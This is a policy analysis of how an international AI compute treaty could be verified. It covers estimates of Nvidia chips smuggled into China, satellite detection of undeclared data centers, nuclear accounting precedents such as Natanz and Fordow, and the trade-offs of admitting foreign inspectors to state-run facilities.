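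The first route starts with diverted chips. Epoch AI listed the chips that prosecutors or journalists said had been diverted in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100e. Half of that comes from one indictment, in which American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The prosecutors explicitly say that $510 million worth of servers reached China, though other passages in the indictment suggest at least half of the total did. Epoch AI discounted the list for false or exaggerated reports, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. Its estimate was about 530,000 H100e, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

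The estimate of total diversion depends most on the share assumed to have come to light. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, a guess that draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60. Assuming the reports of 282,000 diverted H100e are all accurate, the total would be about 350,000 if they made up 80 percent of it and 2.8 million if they made up 10 percent.

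The second method starts with the Chinese market. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold, much as CNAS had done in an earlier estimate. It assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and, for most periods, that each sold roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave about 700,000 H100e, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined the results of the two methods, giving more weight to the first.

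The two routes agree fairly well, but they rely on a few of the same cases. The other published estimates don't offer much independent support either. CNAS put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from that figure to reach 452,000 H100e through 2025. Epoch AI's chip count is only about a quarter higher than ChinaTalk's. The gap in computing power is wider because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips are recent models.

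Shipping records alone would have revealed almost none of this. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, roughly half a percent of the sum in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS says its count understates the total.

### Smuggled is not the same as hidden

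People who smuggle Nvidia chips into China hide them from the US government. Selling the chips inside China is legal, and reporters found dozens of sellers advertising them on online marketplaces. Many of the buyers are presumably companies running ordinary data centers. Under a treaty, the Chinese government could declare all 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips. The United States would learn how many chips had evaded its export controls, but inspectors could check these chips as easily as any others.

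A government can also hide chips that were never smuggled. It might divert part of a domestic factory's output, or take legally imported chips out of a warehouse before the first register is due. The Chinese government also may not know where all the smuggled chips are. Epoch AI's figure is therefore not an estimate of a secret Chinese stock, but it does show how uncertain an outsider can be about imports, which are one entry in the balance.

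Chips smuggled past American export controls could end up hidden from a treaty as well. If Beijing declared them with their serial numbers, American investigators could trace them to the sellers and shut down the supply routes. A government that expected this would have a reason to leave the chips off the register. Negotiators could reduce that risk by agreeing not to use the first register to enforce export controls, though Washington might struggle to win domestic support for such an amnesty.

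### What Plan A assumes China could hide

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* contains the most detailed public estimate of how many chips a state could hide. The scenario follows a strategy called Plan A, in which the United States and China locate existing chips, control the supply of new ones and audit each other's data centers. It assumes a world stock of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. In the branch where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25 percent of that stock.

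Epoch AI's range for smuggling is 1.31 million H100e wide, more than two and a half times the hidden stock of 500,000. That range also comes from a time when the world has much less compute, only about 22 million H100e in total, since 660,000 is 3 percent of it. If American estimates of Chinese imports were no better in 2029 than they are now, the hidden stock would fall within the margin of error.

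Plan A expects much better information than Epoch AI had. Epoch AI worked from indictments and news reports, while Plan A would put auditors in chip factories and trace existing chips through the customer records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC. With those records, the monitoring state would no longer have to guess how many brokers there are. It would still have to find out where each chip went after the first sale, and the Megaspeed case shows that a large buyer can lose track, or appear to lose track, of tens of thousands of chips.

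Discussions of the plan often cite another figure, 98.5 percent. It comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario but says the project has not officially endorsed his account. He writes that the team thinks it could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, but later in the post he applies the percentage to China's chips alone, which would be a very different number of chips.

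| Estimate | Share | Amount in a world of 200 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% of the world's stock | 500,000 |
| What China could divert without giving the US unambiguous evidence (80% range) | 0.1–1.4% of the world's stock | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
| Median of the team's estimates, before allowing for detection | 0.75% of the world's stock | 1.5 million |
| Untraced chips in Astral Codex Ten, first reading | 1.5% of the world's stock | 3 million |
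| Untraced chips in Astral Codex Ten, second reading | 1.5% of China's stock | 270,000, if China has 9% of the world's chips, as Epoch AI's figures imply for 2025 |

The first reading fits the project's own numbers better. The project expresses China's possible diversion as a share of the world's compute, and the top of its range, 1.4 percent, is close to Alexander's 1.5 percent. On that reading, monitors would find roughly 98.5 percent of the world's compute if the cheating went very well, and the scenario's 500,000 H100e is a fairly mild case, since three million hidden H100e would be six times as many.

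In their summary of a podcast about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox give a similar figure for where chips are located. They put about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute in large data centers that governments could declare, but governments might not declare all of it.

Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they say they remain substantially uncertain. The diversion estimate assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently and that China starts preparing one year ahead. The team thinks a covert project with 500,000 H100e would very probably be caught after it started, but is less sure of this than of other parts of the plan. In a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one member estimates a roughly 10 percent chance that a covert project would secretly reach AI better than the top human experts before 2040,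 and a 50 percent chance that the deal would collapse or badly weaken by then.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the two sides would still have to trust each other's first declarations of compute. This is overstated for imported chips, because the monitoring state can check the declaration against the seller's records. The objection is much stronger for chips a country makes itself, and a state project could strengthen it further.

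### Who else keeps a record

Matching records are most convincing when different organisations keep them for their own reasons. In a private chip industry, the designer keeps records to get paid and the buyer keeps them to claim its warranty. A state project would control more of these records the further up the supply chain it reached.

| Record | A US project that merges only the AI developers | A Chinese project that also commands the chipmakers |
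|---|---|---|
| Processors made | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | A factory under the project |
| Chips sold | Nvidia and other designers | The project transfers chips to itself |
| Servers built | Private server makers | A firm under the project |
| Border crossings | Taiwanese and American customs | None for domestic chips |
| Chips installed | The project | The project |

The American merger in the table would bring only one of the five records under the project. The Chinese merger would bring in all five for domestic chips, so the monitoring state would have no separate records to compare. Private companies can come close to this level of control without state help. Huawei designs AI chips, builds servers and runs its own cloud, and Google installs many of the chips it designs in its own data centers. However, outside factories still make Google's chips and keep their own records.

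If a government classified private companies' chip purchases, foreigners could no longer read the records, but each company would still keep its own. Inspectors who later gained access could compare one company's books with another's. If a single organisation made, bought and installed the chips, there might never have been a second set of books to compare.

Nvidia's and TSMC's records give Washington a good independent check on China's chip imports, but they are less useful to Beijing as a check on America, because Nvidia is an American company and Taiwan depends heavily on American support. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that Washington had asked both firms to leave something out. Plan A would let each country take part in auditing the other's chip supply, and an American state project would make this auditing more important to China.

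Foreign suppliers' records may soon cover a smaller share of China's AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts 295 billion plan to build a national AI data center* describes a planned national data center network that would have to buy 80 percent of its chips from domestic makers. If the network bought a million chips, foreign sellers would have records of at most about 200,000. The other 800,000 would appear only in Chinese records, whoever owned the data centers.

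Outsiders could still set an upper limit on Chinese production. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's most advanced stable production line was running above 93 percent of capacity and that a shortage of advanced memory limited how many chips Huawei could assemble. Huawei shipped around 812,000 chips in the year before the report. The limit would be loose because it depends on the share of processors that work, which outsiders might not know. If a factory made 30,000 wafers with 60 processors on each, a success rate of 40 percent would give 720,000 chips and a rate of 50 percent would give 900,000, a difference of 180,000.

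State buyers sometimes leave a better public record of their purchases than private ones. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years, and finds that the military is acquiring advanced American chips. A private company would have had no reason to publish its purchases. But these documents cover only purchases that the military was willing to advertise, and a closed project could stop issuing public tenders.

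State ownership might also make some smuggled chips easier to count. Epoch AI's range is so wide partly because nobody knows how many brokers there are or how much they sell. A state project that bought chips through one office, and took over those that companies had already bought from brokers, would bring much of that trade into a single set of purchase records. These records would be more useful to the monitoring state than any estimate, provided they were accurate and the project's government shared them. Two governments that opened their nuclear accounts in the 1990s show how much such records can prove.

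### Two sets of nuclear accounts

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It declared its enriched uranium to the IAEA, but inspectors' early calculations for the enrichment plant did not balance. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme, and the government gave inspectors wide access to sites, staff and the plant's operating records. Although the government had destroyed much of the paperwork on weapon design, the production records had survived, and the IAEA concluded that the plant's likely output was consistent with the declared stock.

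Having one state owner probably helped, because the government could release years of production records without negotiating with private companies. But the government had also given up the weapons and wanted other countries to believe that it had. A state with an active secret AI project could also open its records, but it would have a strong reason not to.

The American plutonium accounts show that records can differ from the physical stock even when a government is trying to be open. In 1996, the US Department of Energy published a history of the plutonium the government had made or acquired since 1944, about 111.4 tonnes. The books and the stock differed by 2.8 tonnes. The department attributed this largely to poor early estimates of what reactors had produced, measurement errors, and plutonium left in equipment and waste. A 2012 update reduced the gap to 2.4 tonnes.

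The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so the original gap was enough for about 350 bombs. Nothing suggests that the United States had hidden that much. But a foreign inspector could not have used the accounts to prove that it hadn't, even though the state had owned the material from the start.

The gap was about 2.5 percent of all the plutonium the government had acquired. An error of the same proportion in a stock of 20 million H100e would be 500,000 H100e, as much as the covert project has in *AI 2040*. A chip count should be more accurate, because chips are whole units with serial numbers, while plutonium can collect in pipes. The closest equivalent to plutonium waste is the factory's scrap, since working processors could be diverted by recording them as rejects. If factories kept their rejected processors until inspectors had counted them and tested a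 sample, inspectors would have a way to check the failure rate a state chipmaker reported.

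## Finding data centers that were never declared

A chip balance might show that 100,000 H100e are missing, but not where they are. To find them, a monitoring state has to look for the building that houses them. Large data centers are conspicuous because they usually take more than a year to build, some use as much electricity as a city, and nearly all of that electricity becomes heat that has to leave the building. A state project could make them more conspicuous by gathering its chips in a few enormous sites. But it could also make them harder to find by building on closed land, exempting itself from permits and announcing nothing.

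### What gives a large site away

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, placed around the walls or on the roof; rows of backup generators alongside the building; and a substation that connects it to the grid. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a building of the same size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

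Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite are detailed enough to show when builders clear land and add roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. These images sometimes also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's entry *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites cars parked at the doors and a coloured blur on many of the fans as evidence that two buildings were operating. Thermal cameras offer another clue, because a working data center may stay at about the same temperature all day.

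Data centers also leave written records. In the United States, a company normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit lists the number and size of the generators. Grid operators report large new customers, and building contractors advertise their work. Elon Musk has posted details of his company xAI's data centers on social media.

Epoch AI usually starts with written sources and then turns to satellite images. For example, after The New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of Madison County, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Without the report, it would have had no reason to search that county. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images much better for following construction at a known site than for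 finding an unknown one. A state that published nothing would therefore remove the usual starting point for a search, though its building would still be visible in satellite images.

### From fans to chips

Once Epoch AI has found a site, it estimates how much power the computers inside can use, which it calls IT power:

IT power = (capacity of each cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

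The capacity of each cooling unit depends on its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. The overhead allows for the other heat the units remove, such as heat from lighting and power supplies.

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the cooling estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, but Epoch AI's estimates have been closer than that in practice. Where another figure was available for comparison, its model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch AI expects four in five of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4, so if it estimates 100 megawatts (MW) for a site, the true figure is probably between about 70 and 140 MW. Mistaking one kind of cooling unit for another can cause a larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, far too much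 for a building of that size.

Other visible equipment helps catch such mistakes. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes Epoch AI's study of a Huawei data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The cooling equipment suggested a capacity of 286 MW across four buildings, three of them already running. The substation could supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW, so the three figures were roughly consistent.

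Estimating a site's computing capacity from its power is harder, because the roof looks the same whichever chips are inside. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from what the owner has been buying. At Horinger, it used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the site held the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. If a state project kept its purchases secret, foreign analysts could still estimate its power fairly well, but their estimate of its computing capacity would be poor.

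### What the 15 percent figure means

Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025 with 13 large American sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that these sites held 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered worldwide, or about 15 percent, which left about 85 percent missing from the database. Jacobs reversed the figure's meaning in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, writing that a "hidden subset" of obscure facilities accounted for roughly 15 percent of AI compute. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted Epoch AI correctly.

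Epoch AI had started with the largest sites in one country and expected to add more, so the 85 percent wasn't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the coverage at 44 percent in September 2026, across 86 sites. By 3 December the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. The database still leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, and Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many data centers below 100 MW.

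The growth in coverage shows how much a small team can find with public sources, but it is weak evidence of how often the team would find a site whose owner was trying to hide it. The team found many of the sites in the database through company announcements and news reports, which a government running a secret project would try to prevent.

### The same computing on less power

Newer chips do more computing with each megawatt, so a given amount of compute needs less cooling and a smaller power supply every year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows how quickly this is happening at one site in Nebraska. As of September 2026, the site had an estimated 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power. Epoch AI projects that it will have 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. The power needed for 500,000 H100e, the size of the covert Chinese project in *AI 2040*, depends heavily on which ratio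 applies:

| Chips like those in | H100e per MW | Power for 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| The first Omaha building, opened in 2024 | 506 | 988 MW |
| The whole site in September 2026 | 840 | 595 MW |
| The whole site as projected for 2028 | 2,289 | 218 MW |
| The fifth building alone, projected for 2028 | 5,076 | 99 MW |

The two figures for the whole site are averages of old and new chips. A government building a secret site in 2028 with only the newest chips would be closer to the last row, at about 99 MW. That figure is a projection, since the land for the fourth and fifth buildings was still empty in May 2026. The figures exclude cooling and other overheads, which typically add 20 to 50 percent.

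Epoch AI expects each Omaha building to use 79 MW, but the first holds the equivalent of 40,000 H100 chips and the fifth would hold the equivalent of 401,000. If their cooling equipment were similar, the two buildings would look much the same from above. An analyst who knew the power but not the age of the chips could misjudge a building's computing capacity by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of two for cooling.

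A Chinese site might be easier to find because its chips would need more power for the same computation. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as China's. If Google's 2028 chips had the same advantage, the 218 MW site in the table would need about 546 MW with Chinese chips. A site that used smuggled Nvidia chips would not need this extra power.

Efficiency gains also help a government hide a data center only if it can get new chips. If it hides 500,000 H100e of today's hardware when a treaty begins, those chips will need as much power in 2030 as they do now. To run the same amount of compute at a smaller site, it would have to replace them with newer chips that the supply chain monitors had also missed. Good chip counting would therefore keep hidden sites large enough to find.

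Whether the trend matters also depends on what the treaty tries to prevent. If a fixed amount of compute is dangerous, the site that holds it gets harder to find with each new generation of chips. But if a government tried to match the largest legal projects, its secret site would get easier to find, because Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If the treaty froze the frontier, a cheating government would no longer have to match that growth.

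### How small a site satellites can find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest data center that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e, provided the owner isn't deliberately hiding it. A building for that many chips could have a floor area of just 2,000 square metres, but it would need cooling equipment normally found on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A data center a tenth as powerful can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 H100e fits in a shipping container.

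The 10 MW limit comes from a single test of image-recognition software, which recognised every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Since the test included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the software's limit could be anywhere in that range. Intelligence agencies may also do better than open research.

This seems to conflict with the Federation of American Scientists' doubts about finding even very large data centers from scratch, but the difference is probably that recognising a data center in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. A search would also turn up many lawful sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. They also cite a figure of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites could tell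 an AI data center from any other kind. A satellite search would therefore produce a list of buildings to investigate, which a government could shorten considerably if it had a good record of the lawful ones.

The 10 MW limit is also measured in power, and the amount of computing that fits under it is growing. Ten megawatts would power about 8,400 H100e at Omaha's current average and about 50,000 at the ratio projected for the fifth building. Satellites might therefore no longer be enough in 2028 to enforce a treaty threshold that could be enforced with them today.

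Deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. They call this part of their analysis very uncertain. Ownership records set a looser limit on the size of a hidden site. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unexplained, which is the most a hidden site could hold. This limit would become weaker if a large state project stopped reporting its chip purchases.

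### A few very large sites

A state project could make satellite monitoring easier by concentrating its chips at a few sites. In Epoch AI's database, the largest site by computing power is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.1 million H100 equivalents and 946 MW of IT power. If a government moved its project into ten sites of that size, a monitoring state could check each one regularly for new halls, extra cooling or a larger substation. It could also compare the government's statements with the images. The Federation of American Scientists did this at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Images taken earlier that month showed parts of the foundations were still missing.

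Large data centers also take time to build, so foreign governments would often see a new site long before its chips were running. The third Omaha building took about 20 months from foundation to operation, and the sites Epoch AI tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt. Governments would have no such warning about a site that was already finished when the treaty began.

Concentrating chips in a few large data centers mostly helps a monitoring state watch the sites it already knows about. A government that wanted to cheat could put its declared chips in ten huge data centers and hide the rest elsewhere. The hidden site would stand out more only if the government had also emptied the country's smaller AI data centers, so that any still running needed an explanation. A merger of the leading developers wouldn't empty those smaller sites, because the many smaller owners outside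 the merger would still need their own data centers.

Private companies can also build very large sites without merging. They own Colossus 2 and the other sites at the top of Epoch AI's list. The gain from a state project would therefore be smaller in the United States than in a country whose chips are scattered among many modest data centers.

### Closed land and missing paperwork

Governments can exempt important projects from the rules that produce a paper trail. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025) has proposed "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, partly on federal land where local authorities have little control. To speed up approval, it suggested using exemptions from environmental review for national security and classified information. IFP wanted faster construction and better protection against spies, and private firms would help build the zones, but foreign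 monitors would still have fewer documents to read. However, each zone would need almost five times the power of the largest site in Epoch AI's database, so it would be very hard to hide from satellites.

Outsiders can also compare a site's equipment with its permits. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site in Memphis. In 2025, a survey flight photographed 35, and after public complaints xAI began to remove the extra ones. The city's power utility had also published the locations and capacities of nearby substations. If the same data center stood on a military base, there might be no public permit, and the utility might not publish substation details. The government could also ban flights over the site, but satellites could still photograph the turbines.

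A government could also generate its own power, which would keep the site out of the records of grid operators and utilities, but the generating equipment can be as visible as the data center. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* describes how Al Jazeera's open-source unit followed a new AI campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Satellites recorded the site's change from farmland and a small village to a working data center in about 15 months. The campus has 420 MW of wind power and large batteries. Its developer, Envision, publicises the project, so the investigators already knew where to look.

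Public researchers could also lose access to some satellite images. During the 2026 war with Iran, American satellite companies cut off journalists and researchers under pressure from the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *How Chinese satellites have boosted Iran's war effort*. Chinese companies released pictures of the same region. China has more than 640 remote-sensing satellites, and the operator of its largest constellation plans to be able to photograph any place on Earth every ten minutes. The US government could therefore limit the images available to Epoch AI without hiding much from the Chinese government.

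Most of these losses would come from secrecy rather than consolidation. A private company working under security classification could also build on a military base, with the same exemptions and closed airspace. Consolidation would mainly affect the financial records. Epoch AI's cost model puts the fifth Omaha building at about $3 billion. A listed company would have to account to its investors for that sum, even if it said nothing about the site, while a government could pay from a secret budget. In countries where the state already owns the utilities and the builders, it may control most of these records before any merger.

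A treaty could restore some of the lost information. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recommends commitments like those in the START treaties, to prevent interference with satellites and help the parties exchange data. If the treaty also required reports on data centers under construction, as a version of the Additional Protocol for chips would, an unreported building would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove what was inside.

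Without such rules, monitoring states would rely more on intelligence agencies. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress urges American agencies to get better at locating foreign compute by combining intercepted communications, human sources, satellite and infrared images, and chip records. It compares this to how they track nuclear material to support IAEA investigations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also predicts that the search for covert AI projects would resemble past searches for secret weapons programmes. A state project's exemption from permits would not block these sources, but its guards and staff vetting might.

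### How outsiders found Natanz and Fordow

Iran built two uranium enrichment plants that it did not declare until others had discovered them. Construction of the first, at Natanz, began around 2000. In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, named the site at a press conference in Washington. That December, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, published commercial satellite images of the site and identified it as an enrichment plant. IAEA officials visited in February 2003.

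Satellites could photograph the huge excavations at Natanz from the beginning, but independent researchers needed the exiles' tip to know which excavation mattered. American intelligence had reportedly noticed the site earlier, so governments could probably see more than the public date of discovery suggests.

The second plant, Fordow, is inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders announced that they knew. American officials said they had been watching the site for several years but waited to disclose it because a tunnel under construction could have many purposes, and they wanted to be sure of this one. Iran said it had decided in 2007 to build the plant, but the IAEA then obtained older commercial images that showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. A government that hides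 a data center today would likewise risk being exposed by images that nobody has examined yet.

State secrecy hid Natanz for at least two years and Fordow for at least three, but outsiders eventually found both. Satellite images confirmed what the sites were and when work on them had started. The first public lead on Natanz came from people, and governments have never fully explained what led them to Fordow. Nobody can calculate the success rate of such searches from these two finds without knowing how many sites were missed.

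A large data center should be easier to spot than Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran designed Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges, which use a small fraction of the power that 500,000 H100e would need, even with the chips projected for 2028. The data center would also release far more heat. Burying it would hide the halls but not the need for power and cooling, and intelligence agencies already have methods for detecting underground construction.

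It would be harder to prove that a hidden data center was illegal than to prove the same of a secret enrichment plant. An enrichment plant inside a mountain has few innocent explanations, but a 100 MW data center resembles many lawful ones. The monitoring state would also have less time. Governments could take years to confirm Fordow's purpose because the plant had still not enriched any uranium when Iran declared it. A hidden data center could start training a model as soon as its chips were running and might finish within months.

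## Letting foreign inspectors into a state facility

A satellite can help another country find a suspicious building, but counting the chips inside usually requires sending inspectors in. Even governments with nothing to hide seldom admit a rival's inspectors. A state project would give the government full control over who enters, but also more reasons to keep foreigners out.

### Enough access to catch a cheat, and no more

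Governments could save enormous sums by agreeing to limit arms, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a government can always prove its honesty by opening its territory to inspectors. But inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

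An agreement is possible only at a level of access that meets two conditions:

minimum that deters cheating ≤ access ≤ maximum that is safe to allow

Coe and Vaynman measure access by the chance that it would expose cheating. The minimum access an agreement needs depends on how tempting it is to cheat. The maximum is the point beyond which the monitoring state would do better to use what its inspectors had learned to launch an attack or arm itself than to keep the agreement. An inspected state that expects this will refuse such access. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement will hold, even if both governments would be better off with one.

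To find the lower limit, Coe and Vaynman compare what a cheat expects to lose with what it expects to gain. Cheating does not pay if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt to cheat, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one short period. S is the total benefit of the agreement, G is how much more the cheat gets from succeeding than from being punished, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts later payoffs. Suppose S is 2, G is 10, k is 0.2 and δ is 0.95. If an attempt has a 15 percent chance of succeeding, monitoring must have at least a 58 percent chance of exposing it. If the attempt's chance of success is 18 percent, that minimum rises to 75 percent.

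Consolidation could cause a rise like that, because a single state project could put all its chips on a forbidden training run at once, while several companies would first have to agree to pool theirs. The minimum may be higher still for AI. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state that cheats successfully reveals its new strength immediately to gain bargaining power, but a government that had secretly trained a powerful model might prefer to use it quietly.

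Suppose a country can offer inspectors three levels of access. Each level has a chance of detecting a violation and an "exposure" score from 0 to 100 for the militarily useful information inspectors learn in the process. The country can tolerate a score of up to 40.

| Access | Private firms: detection | Private firms: exposure | State project: detection | State project: exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
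| Walk round the outside and read the electricity meters | 40% | 10 | 40% | 10 |
| Enter the halls and count the chips | 70% | 30 | 80% | 50 |
| Also read the job records and question the staff | 90% | 60 | 95% | 90 |
| Limit | At least 58% | At most 40 | At least 75% | At most 40 |

Inspections must detect enough without exposing too much. With private firms, counting the chips meets both conditions. After the firms merge into a single state project, inspectors can arrive with less warning, so they detect more. But the government has also moved military work into the same halls, so counting the chips exposes too much. Walking around the outside detects too little, so no level of access meets both conditions.

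If the project kept its military work in other buildings, exposure in the halls would fall back to 30. Counting the chips would be acceptable again and would catch more cheating than before the merger. The numbers are invented, but in this example the outcome depends on what else is in the building with the chips.

### Entry without a warrant

American law on chemical weapons inspections most clearly shows how state ownership can make monitoring easier. Under the 1998 statute that applies the Chemical Weapons Convention to private industry, the government must first ask a plant's owner or operator for consent. If they refuse, which they may do "for any reason or no reason", the government has to go to a judge.

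For a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant. A judge must issue one promptly if the government shows, among other things, that the plant is subject to routine inspection and that the inspectors chose it by the treaty's procedures. For most commercial plants, the government must also show that the site has had at most one routine inspection so far that year.

A challenge inspection, which one member country requests because it suspects another of a violation, is harder to arrange. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. The government must also give the judge the evidence or reasons that the requesting country supplied. No country requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well this would work in practice.

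Under an AI treaty with the same rules, a monitoring state's evidence against a private data center might be a satellite image of extra cooling units and a gap in the chip balance. An American judge might not consider that enough for a warrant. If the state also had an informant inside the company, it would have to decide whether to risk exposing that person to get the warrant.

The statute also bars inspectors from research and personnel data unless the Convention requires access. An AI law that copied this exclusion could keep inspectors from seeing a laboratory's training records. According to the U.S. Code's *Consents, warrants, and complementary access*, Congress used a similar consent-or-warrant procedure for IAEA visits under the Additional Protocol, so that procedure would probably be the starting point for AI too.

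A government that owned the data center could consent to inspections itself. It could promise in the treaty to admit inspectors within hours, and no company could delay them in court. Fast access would be an advantage in checking chips, because a data center's operators can change what the machines are doing much faster than a chemical plant's operators can dismantle a production line.

However, a government can get much of this advantage without owning anything. Belfield proposes letting companies hold large numbers of chips only if they accept oversight, and the conditions could include advance consent to foreign inspection. The advantage also depends on the country. American companies can resist a search in court, but a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse if Beijing told it to admit inspectors, so Beijing would gain less from taking ownership.

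The 1998 statute also lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. This power covers both private and government sites, so a merger would not change it. But a merger would make him more likely to use it, because a site that holds the state's most capable models is easier to describe as a security risk than a company's customer service servers.

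A company that blocks an authorised inspection breaks the law, and prosecutors can act against it. If the President refuses to let inspectors into a state facility, there is nobody to prosecute. The refusal could still put the United States in breach of the treaty, but the inspectors would have no access while diplomats argued about it.

### What else is in the building

Coe and Vaynman come close to comparing private and state ownership directly. They imagine two countries. In the first, the press is free, and the sites to be inspected belong to civilian firms with no role in defence or policing. In the second, the government controls the press and the military owns the sites. Inspections are riskier for the second country because they could reveal the state of its forces, the extent of corruption or quarrels within the army.

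This supports the view that a state project would be harder to inspect, but the two countries differ in press freedom and the role of the military as well as in ownership. A democracy that put a civilian ministry in charge of its AI project would fall between the two.

A merged project would still keep several kinds of secrets close together. A visit gives a spy the chance to recruit a technician or plant a device, even though an inspector can't read model weights by looking at a rack. The layout of the network may reveal how the project trains its models. If the armed forces use the same chips, records of when they are busiest may reveal when an operation is being planned. A visit to one of the merged project's data centers could put the whole country's lead at risk, whereas a visit to a separate company's data center risks mainly that company's secrets.

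A government may also want to hide how weak it is. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. British officials worried that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to protect it from Germany. A government whose AI project had fallen behind would have a similar reason to refuse a chip count, even if it was obeying the treaty.

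The same governments did agree to limit large warships, because spies and newspapers could see the ships being built, so nobody had to inspect them. The biggest data centers are about as conspicuous as battleships. A treaty that limited only the number and size of data centers might therefore work without inspectors, but one that limited what the chips do would probably need them.

Negotiators can sometimes find a form of inspection that reveals fewer secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and industrial processes. The Americans later proposed intrusive inspections at only one missile factory, using a sensor that could detect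 whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

Soviet leaders also reconsidered, after concluding that their military was resisting inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic waste and incompetence. The managers of a state AI project might resist for the same reason if a third of their expensive chips stood idle. The two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987, then stationed American inspectors outside a state factory at Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors outside a private contractor's plant in Utah. Neither state nor private ownership prevented inspection once the method protected the other secrets on the site.

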